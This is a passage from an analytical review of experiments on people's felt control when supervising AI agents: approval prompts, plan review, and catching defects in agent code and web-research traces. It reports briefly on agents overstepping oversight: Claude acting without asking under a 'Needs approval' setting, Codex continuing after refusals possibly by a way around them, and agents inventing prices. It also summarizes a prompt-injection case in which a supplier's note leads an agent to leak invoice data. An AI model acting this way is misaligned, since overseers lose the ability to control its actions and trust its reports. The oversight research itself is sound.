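| Binding score, experiment 1 | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Binding score, experiment 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people rated their control lower but showed stronger binding. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings fell because people felt less responsible when someone else could step in. The binding may have grown stronger because acting was more of a choice when people could have left the job to Bobby.

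The evidence from the ratings is stronger. In the second experiment, they did not change significantly when the partner, Bobby, only watched, but they were clearly lower when he could act. The binding score with Bobby watching fell between the scores in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't show that binding increases only when the partner can act.

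Other studies of binding with a partner disagree. *Temporal binding and social perception* notes that several earlier experiments found stronger binding in social situations, even when people only believed that another person was involved. But in its preregistered analysis, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found no overall difference in binding between people acting alone, with a computer and with another person. In an experiment by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall, two people pressed a key together. Both showed binding, but only the one who had started the press claimed responsibility for the tone. Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding when the partner was a computer.

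The lower control ratings with Bobby may have been accurate, because having a backup reduces how much difference a person's own action makes. A participant who never pressed the key would have lost the maximum on every trial when working alone, but on only about 70% of trials with Bobby. A participant who always pressed in time would never have lost it in either case. For the outcome "lose the maximum", ΔP is therefore −1 alone and about −0.7 with Bobby.

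That can't explain everything. In experiments by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues, which Le and colleagues were following up, people stopped a balloon from bursting and rated their control lower when they worked with a robot that could also stop it. Their ratings did not fall with a mechanical pump as the partner. If the pump was just as likely to stop the balloon, people had the same real control with both partners, and only the robot changed how they felt. An AI agent that writes in the first person might seem more like the robot than the pump. But in the first experiment with Bobby, people's general tendency to see human qualities in machines did not predict how much control they felt.

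### Giving an order

Someone who gives an agent a task hands over all the actions that follow. Psychologists first studied this kind of delegation between people. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) had 28 people work in pairs and take turns as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key, which caused a tone, and the follower responded to the tone by pressing another key. Both estimated the delay between the leader's keypress and the tone, and between the tone and the follower's keypress.

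Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both delays. Pfister and colleagues conclude that leaders felt agency over both the follower's action and the tone. Followers are an imperfect comparison, though, because they had to react quickly during the second delay while leaders just waited.

In a second experiment, the follower's keypress caused another tone. According to Didion and colleagues, neither person seemed to feel agency over that final tone. They also cite *Only giving orders?* (2018), by Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, which found that people felt more agency over the final outcome when they acted themselves than when they told someone else to act.

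Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. In their first study, with 35 people in the analysis, a keypress caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square moved that way. In the second study, there was no beep, and the keypress directly triggered the voice, which said "left" or "right". A game character then moved that way and won or lost points, which gave people a reason to care about the result. In some blocks, people chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

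Among the 47 people analysed in the second study, the average error was −41.9 ms for the delay between the keypress and the voice, and +30.6 ms for the delay between the voice and the movement. The first error differed significantly from zero, and the second fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency for the computer's response but not for the final outcome. Choosing the direction made no difference to either error.

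This conclusion goes further than the method allows. Longer delays tend to produce different errors from shorter ones, so Didion and colleagues first used a regression to remove the effect of length. The remaining errors average about zero, so if those for one delay are below zero, those for the other must be above it. The result shows that one delay seemed shorter relative to the other, but without a matched condition in which people only watched, it can't show that binding was present for one and absent for the other.

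People's considered answers did depend on what they had commanded. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and won points, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, whether they won or lost. Almost nobody chose to lose points, so the study can't show how people judge a specific command that ends badly.

These answers matched their real control over the direction, which was complete with the arrow keys and zero with the space bar. But they had been asked how much they caused the character to move, and it wouldn't have moved unless they pressed a key. They seem to have answered a question about the direction instead. Someone who tells an agent to "tidy up these files" might similarly feel that they hardly caused it to delete a particular file, even though it wouldn't have done so without their instruction.

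Felt control may also depend on who else has given the machine instructions. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, found that people felt less agency when a third party programmed or operated the robot, and that this mattered more than whether the robot acted autonomously. Letting people control the programming themselves raised their sense of agency. The sample was only 21 people from one American university. If the result carries over to workplaces, employees may feel less in control of an agent when the IT department wrote its standing instructions than when they wrote them themselves, even if the agent is equally autonomous in both cases.

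### Taking instructions from a chatbot

Agents sometimes ask people to do things for them, such as log in to an account or run a command, so the person carries out an action the machine chose. Edwards (2025), in *Social influences on the sense of agency*, tested a simple version of this with 40 students. They pressed a left or right key and heard a tone after 100, 400 or 700 ms. In one condition they chose the key themselves, in another the experimenter told them which to press, and in a third an animated chatbot called Cogito told them.

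The students' estimates of the delay averaged 434 ms when they chose freely, 457 ms when the experimenter instructed them and 466 ms when Cogito did. Only the difference between choosing freely and obeying Cogito was statistically significant. In a second study, another 40 students gave significantly lower ratings of control under both kinds of instruction than when they chose freely.

Edwards had expected people to keep more of their sense of agency when instructed by a chatbot than by a human, since a chatbot isn't physically present. The averages showed the opposite, but the difference in binding between the chatbot, Cogito, and the experimenter was far from statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Zeynep Barlas also found that instructions reduced felt control by about the same amount whether they came from a person or a robot, so the instruction seems to matter more than who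 gives it.

Either key produced the tone, so the students had the same real control over it in every condition. Instructions took away only their choice of which key to press and, to some extent, when to press it. As in Chen and Zhang's balloon study, people felt less in control when they lost choices that did not affect the outcome.

### Why lower felt control may be accurate

These experiments suggest that handing work to a machine often lowers felt control. People can still feel in control when the machine improves the result without obviously overriding them, or when they give a specific command and the result is good. The experiments don't show that people overestimate or underestimate their control. Someone who hands over part of a task usually does have less control, so feeling less in control may be accurate.

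Most of the studies didn't measure real control. Ueda and colleagues knew exactly how much influence the joystick had, and they found that felt control did not track it. But if people give the same rating with full influence and with a tenth of it, they may be overrating their control in the second case or underrating it in the first.

Le and colleagues could have checked for either error by asking participants, "If you never pressed the key, how many of the next 100 circles would turn red?" When Bobby could act, the correct answer would have been about 70. Someone who answered 100 would have overestimated how much depended on them, and someone who answered 40 would have underestimated it.

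These experiments also hardly tested whether people can recognise when a machine is about to do something wrong. Participants in the autopilot experiment weren't looking for bad headings, and nobody had to decide whether Cogito's instructions were safe to follow.

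## Approving an agent's actions and plans

People answering an approval prompt have to recognise a bad action before it happens, which the experiments with autopilots and joysticks hardly tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is a typical example. Its language model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The surrounding software checks the action against the user's rules, which can block it, allow it or require the user's approval. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action, reject it, or approve it and stop further questions of the same kind.

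### What the prompt leaves out

Approval prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example `python3 setup.py`. It looks like a routine installation, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Human review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, people had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information, with some reports involving both.

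Even a full description of one action may not be enough for a person to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

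Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw an ordinary prompt caught 45% of the bad requests and blocked 8% of the good ones. Another 20, who also saw the exact action, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps, caught 68% of the bad requests and blocked 13% of the good ones. By the formula given earlier, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, so the extra information helped people tell the requests apart and didn't just make them more suspicious. But it also raised the median decision time from 16 to 39 seconds. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take more than an hour instead of 27 minutes.

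Participants also reported their confidence in each decision. Hossain and colleagues scored it by the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. With the ordinary prompt, participants scored 0.210 and were right 68.3% of the time. They would have scored 0.217 by reporting 68.3% confidence in every decision, so their confidence barely distinguished their right decisions from their wrong ones.

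In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, such as by creating an email draft, under a setting called "Needs approval". Users who chose that setting could reasonably believe that the chatbot would do nothing without their approval.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest test so far of whether people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

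Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
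| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the check. They caught about 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. People may stop reading as a session goes on. But people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, so unless the vendor fixed the position of the dangerous command in advance, the late group may have included more people who weren't reading from the start.

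Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may not have behaved as they would at work. Anthropic's post gives no examples of the commands, which makes it hard to judge how obvious the danger was.

More seriously, the post gives no false alarm rate for the testers. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, they couldn't tell the two kinds apart at all. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give a false alarm rate for an earlier version of the automated check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That version also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and Anthropic conceded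 that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

Nobody asked the testers how much control they felt they had, so the experiment can't show whether they overestimated it.

### Feeling in control while approving too much

A smaller experiment measured both false alarms and how in control people felt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

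The 34 people who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and only 5.9% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described actions in everyday language, there were only 18 of them, and well over a third described overreach.

Another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked them about. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who answered every prompt. In a third group, an automated reviewer handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

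Afterwards, participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. The rule-writers' ratings didn't differ reliably from those of either other group, even though the rule-writers had let more overreach through. The study used only one question about control and had few participants, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that people who protected themselves better felt more in control.

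Yan decided what counted as overreach, so some approvals may not show a loss of control. A participant who was happy to spend $12 on travel insurance hadn't lost control by approving it. But Yan's definition can't explain every approval. Before the task, participants had said which actions an assistant should never take on its own initiative, and the rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 such actions they were asked about.

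### Why an approval rate says so little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If 5 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, more than real users do, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. A person who rejected 30 of the 1,000 requests at random would match the 97% rate but, on average, stop less than one of the five harmful actions. People also reject requests for reasons other than danger, such as when the agent is about to edit the wrong file.

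As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules covered programming languages such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A person with a Python rule still gets prompts for other actions and may feel that they are checking the agent's work, but the agent can use a Python script to do almost anything they might refuse.

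Experience may not teach people that their checking is poor. Someone who approves a harmful command finds out only if the damage becomes visible and they can trace it back to the command, and a leaked password may cause trouble months later or never. If 5 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, an overseer who answered 100 prompts a day, 20 days a month, would see 10 harmful requests a month. If they caught 13.6% of those, they would approve almost nine. If they later discovered one in 20 of these mistakes, they would learn of one about every ten weeks, after some 4,600 prompts. The students in Douer and Meyer's study, by contrast, got feedback after every decision.

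### How people stop reading

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Security researchers studied it long before anyone supervised AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions they accepted when installing an app. They also cite a 2010 study that found people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate.

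The history of browser warnings is more encouraging. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, note that so many people ignored early warnings about insecure websites that some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default, and far more people heeded them. Coding agents have so far made the frequency problem worse, since a single task can produce dozens of approval prompts.

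There is also evidence from real work, although it concerns finished code rather than individual commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

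Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it was reasonable. They point out that comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. That could also happen without a loss of attention, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on.

Reading less can also be a sensible response to a long run of harmless prompts. Reading takes time, and an overseer who has seen 50 safe commands has some reason to expect another. But the overseer will then also read less of a harmful request, unless something about it stands out.

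### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

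About three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a good strategy if dangerous requests look dangerous. It wouldn't help with dangerous requests that look routine, such as running `python3 setup.py` or sending an invoice file to the right person.

Most practitioners nevertheless thought they oversaw agents well. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and 73.0% said they fully understand how agents behave, although 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, so their answers can't be compared directly with Anthropic's catch rate. But if 70% of Anthropic's testers had also been paying close attention, those testers could have caught at most one in five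 dangerous commands.

Refusing a request can also give a false sense of control. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

### Do people look harder at plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but doesn't edit the source code until the person approves. The person can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it. After approving it, they can review each edit themselves or leave that to the automated check.

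People may well read plans more closely than commands, because plans are less frequent and describe the work in terms of what the person asked for. Plans also arrive while the person is still thinking about the task, which is why Wang, Li and Tian recommend settling ambiguities at this stage, so that the agent has less to ask about later.

Plans may also be unsatisfactory more often than commands. A plan can be based on a misunderstanding of the goal, leave out a requirement or take an approach the person dislikes, while most commands are small steps that follow from a decision already made. Suppose people read both equally well and reject 60% of the unsatisfactory ones. If 65% of plans and 5% of commands are unsatisfactory, people will reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, as Anthropic observed. People also commonly send plans back to refine them, so a rejection needn't mean that they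 spotted a danger. To find out whether people scrutinise plans more, a researcher would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands and compare how often people catch them.

### Taking part in planning and execution

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether involving people more closely improves results. They had 248 people work with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. These are the shares of tasks that ended correctly:

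| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip planning | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
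| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involvement made no reliable difference overall. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where the plan combined two transactions in one step and the assistant carried out only one. Even there, few people's edits led to a correct result. Editing made the three good plans worse on average, and it led to significantly more failures in setting the alarm. Checking each action helped most with the trip, because the assistant had a good plan but often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

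He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. About half of the answers in each of the four groups were calibrated. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored about the same, because half of the original plans were good. For the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of the answers in each group were calibrated. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

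This measure is too harsh on participants who trusted the flawed credit card plan. Among people with no involvement, 79% trusted that plan, and it led to the right result 78% of the time. For the trip, 81% trusted a plan that He and colleagues rated as perfect, but only 6% of those trips came out right. Someone who approves a plan can judge it correctly and still be badly wrong about what the agent will do with it.

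The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a model that was already old in 2025, and its plans had to follow a strict format with one action per main step. Some of the damage from editing may have come from edits that broke this format. Better agents would make fewer mistakes for people to fix, but people would be just as able to make a good plan worse by editing it.

He and colleagues found that participants who had no influence on the work were the most confident. People who could edit plans were less confident about the planning, and those who could check each action were less confident about the execution. The researchers didn't ask whether participants felt in control, which is different from being confident in the result. Taking part may have shown people how much could go wrong. If so, overseers who only watch an agent's plans may be more confident than those who try to change them, but have less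 reason to be.

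## Reviewing what an agent has done

After an agent has finished, the overseer can still reject or correct its work, but this gives them real control only if they can find its mistakes. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers recorded both how often people found mistakes in AI work and how confident they were afterwards.

### Hidden defects in code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For each task, they read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write a function. They could then read, edit or run the code, or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

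The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed visibly, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements.

The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). After each task, they measured perceived oversight by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the solution met every requirement.

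People readily noticed the visible failures, as we would expect when they couldn't continue until the checks passed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
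| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, while their average confidence varied by no more than 0.7 points. People were most confident about the refunds task, where they did best, but they were nearly as confident about the class times task, where 11 of 12 missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

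Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after). This feedback seems to have helped them find defects without making their confidence a more reliable sign of whether they had found them.

Confidence may have stayed flat partly because people could keep working on a task until they were satisfied. Someone with doubts would presumably keep checking and hand in the code once the doubts had gone, so everyone would be fairly confident by then, however hard the task. The ratings show that people often stopped too early, but not whether they felt any doubt when they first saw the flawed code. Asking for a rating at that stage too would have helped to find out.

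### How the checking failed

Few people simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| They checked only in a general way | 23 |
| They looked into a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
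| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

General checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, were unlikely to expose the missing refunds. Even testing a cancelled charge would have shown nothing wrong. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

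People didn't check more often after seeing their results, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their checks also produced evidence of the defect more often (57% compared with 42%), although this difference could be due to chance.

### Signs that someone has checked properly

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. An employer who judges reviewers by how active they look could therefore easily favour those who miss defects.

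Smart glasses recorded where people looked. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people moved their eyes less often and over shorter distances when they fixed the defect. But those differences disappeared among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Their gaze also settled on something more times per minute when they succeeded, the reverse of the overall pattern. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, or one kind of task from another.

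Programming skill was a better predictor of success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link to success, so people who often delegate work to agents may not get better at reviewing it.

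Seeing an agent fail may also help people catch its defects for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness separated success from failure better than their confidence ratings did. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Finding a defect may have made people feel thorough. If it didn't, people could partly tell when they had checked less carefully, but didn't lower their confidence to match.

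### Knowing and unnoticed lapses

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the tool had been doing well. Some knew they were checking less, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Others noticed only after something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

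Interviews can't show how common unnoticed lapses are, because people can't describe a lapse they never discovered. They do show that people who miss a check don't always have an illusion of control. Someone who deliberately skips reviewing an unimportant script may know that they wouldn't catch a mistake in it, and may be right to rely on the agent. In an unnoticed lapse, by contrast, the person thinks their review offers protection that it doesn't.

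Both kinds probably occurred in the experiment. One participant said afterwards that the tasks hadn't seemed worth much effort because they felt low-stakes. Another assumed the code was correct once the checks passed, despite the warning that the checks were incomplete. Deliberate skipping is unlikely to explain most of the misses, though. People did some extra checking in 37 of the 43 cases, and someone who knew they had barely looked would have little reason to report high confidence that the code met every requirement.

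### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Coding tasks have requirements that a reviewer can test one by one, but when an agent searches the web to answer a question, the reviewer often has only the answer and the trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how people use such traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's interface for an agent that works in a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

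In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

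Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Some had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were right. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as correct for some questions.

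| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also took longest with the specification, averaging almost nine minutes per question compared with six and a half for the other two.

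When explaining why they had accepted wrong answers, half of the participants said at least once that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical. One thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. To decide whether to buy annual passes to the aquarium, a careful person would find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. An agent that does the same will give a wrong answer if it made up one of the prices. A summary of its steps would show the plan but could easily leave out that the price was made up.

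The mere presence of evidence also persuaded some people, even when they had looked at only some of the screenshots. One participant pointed out that a reviewer who follows links to the agent's sources retraces the agent's steps. Checking those links can show that the agent copied a number correctly, but not that it overlooked a better source.

### A clearer display and more misplaced confidence

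In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They judged four using a version of the original display and four using a redesign that added highlighted evidence and a specification linked to the relevant parts of the trace. They had about five minutes per answer and could browse the web freely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

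g = J × (average with redesign − average with original) / standard deviation

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mostly in small samples. For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.64 with the original display and 4.82 with the redesign. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by a standard deviation of 1.34 gives 0.88, and the correction reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

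With the redesign, people caught errors faster (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy was about the same (g = 0.18). The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
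| Confidence after catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with the redesigned display as with the original. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers they had rejected with the original display.

The confidence ratings also became less useful. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were on average 1.4 points less confident when it was wrong than when it was right. An employer could have used that difference to choose which answers to recheck, but it disappeared with the redesign. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured people. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed one even when the trace wrongly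 stated that the agent had met a requirement.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the redesign may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and it may be too narrow because it treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most 12 people. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the difference in accuracy between the two displays look smaller than it would be in everyday use.

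### Confidence and accuracy in other studies

A larger experiment also found that people were as confident in wrong judgements as in right ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers Python functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a stated rule. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of only about 0.6. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

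Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion did raised people's confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, compared with no explanation. People were no more accurate with these explanations (54%) than with none (63%), and the difference could be due to chance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

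In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. They didn't have to repair anything, so finding a fault itself seems to take longer than missing one, which helps to interpret *Looks Fine to Me*. The two studies' findings on expertise conflict, because the programmers' experience in Kaufman and Murali's study did not predict how accurately they judged assertions.

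People's confidence in their review may come from their general beliefs about the tool and themselves rather than from what their checks reveal. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code for a specific task. Over half said they had run the code, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Their confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had no reliable link with the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence that the tool could do the task and that they could have done it alone. The survey didn't measure whether the code was right, so it can't show whether these researchers were overconfident.

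### Confidence in a result is not felt control

Neither the coding experiment nor the three studies of browser traces asked people how in control they felt. It is tempting to treat high confidence as a sign of felt control, on the assumption that someone who is sure the result is right must also be sure they would have caught a mistake. But people can be confident simply because the agent is usually right. If a reviewer fixes every mistake they catch and adds none of their own, then

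chance that the final result is right = 1 − share of flawed work × (1 − catch rate)

If 5% of an agent's results are flawed, someone who never checks anything should still be 95% confident that each result is sound. They can have that confidence while knowing they have no control over quality.

This affects how we read the results of *Looks Fine to Me*. If people fixed every visible failure and broke no correct code, about 80% of the solutions they handed in were right. Someone who couldn't tell which tasks had silent defects could therefore reasonably have been fairly confident about each one. That confidence wouldn't have helped them decide which code to check again, but it needn't mean they thought they were good at finding defects.

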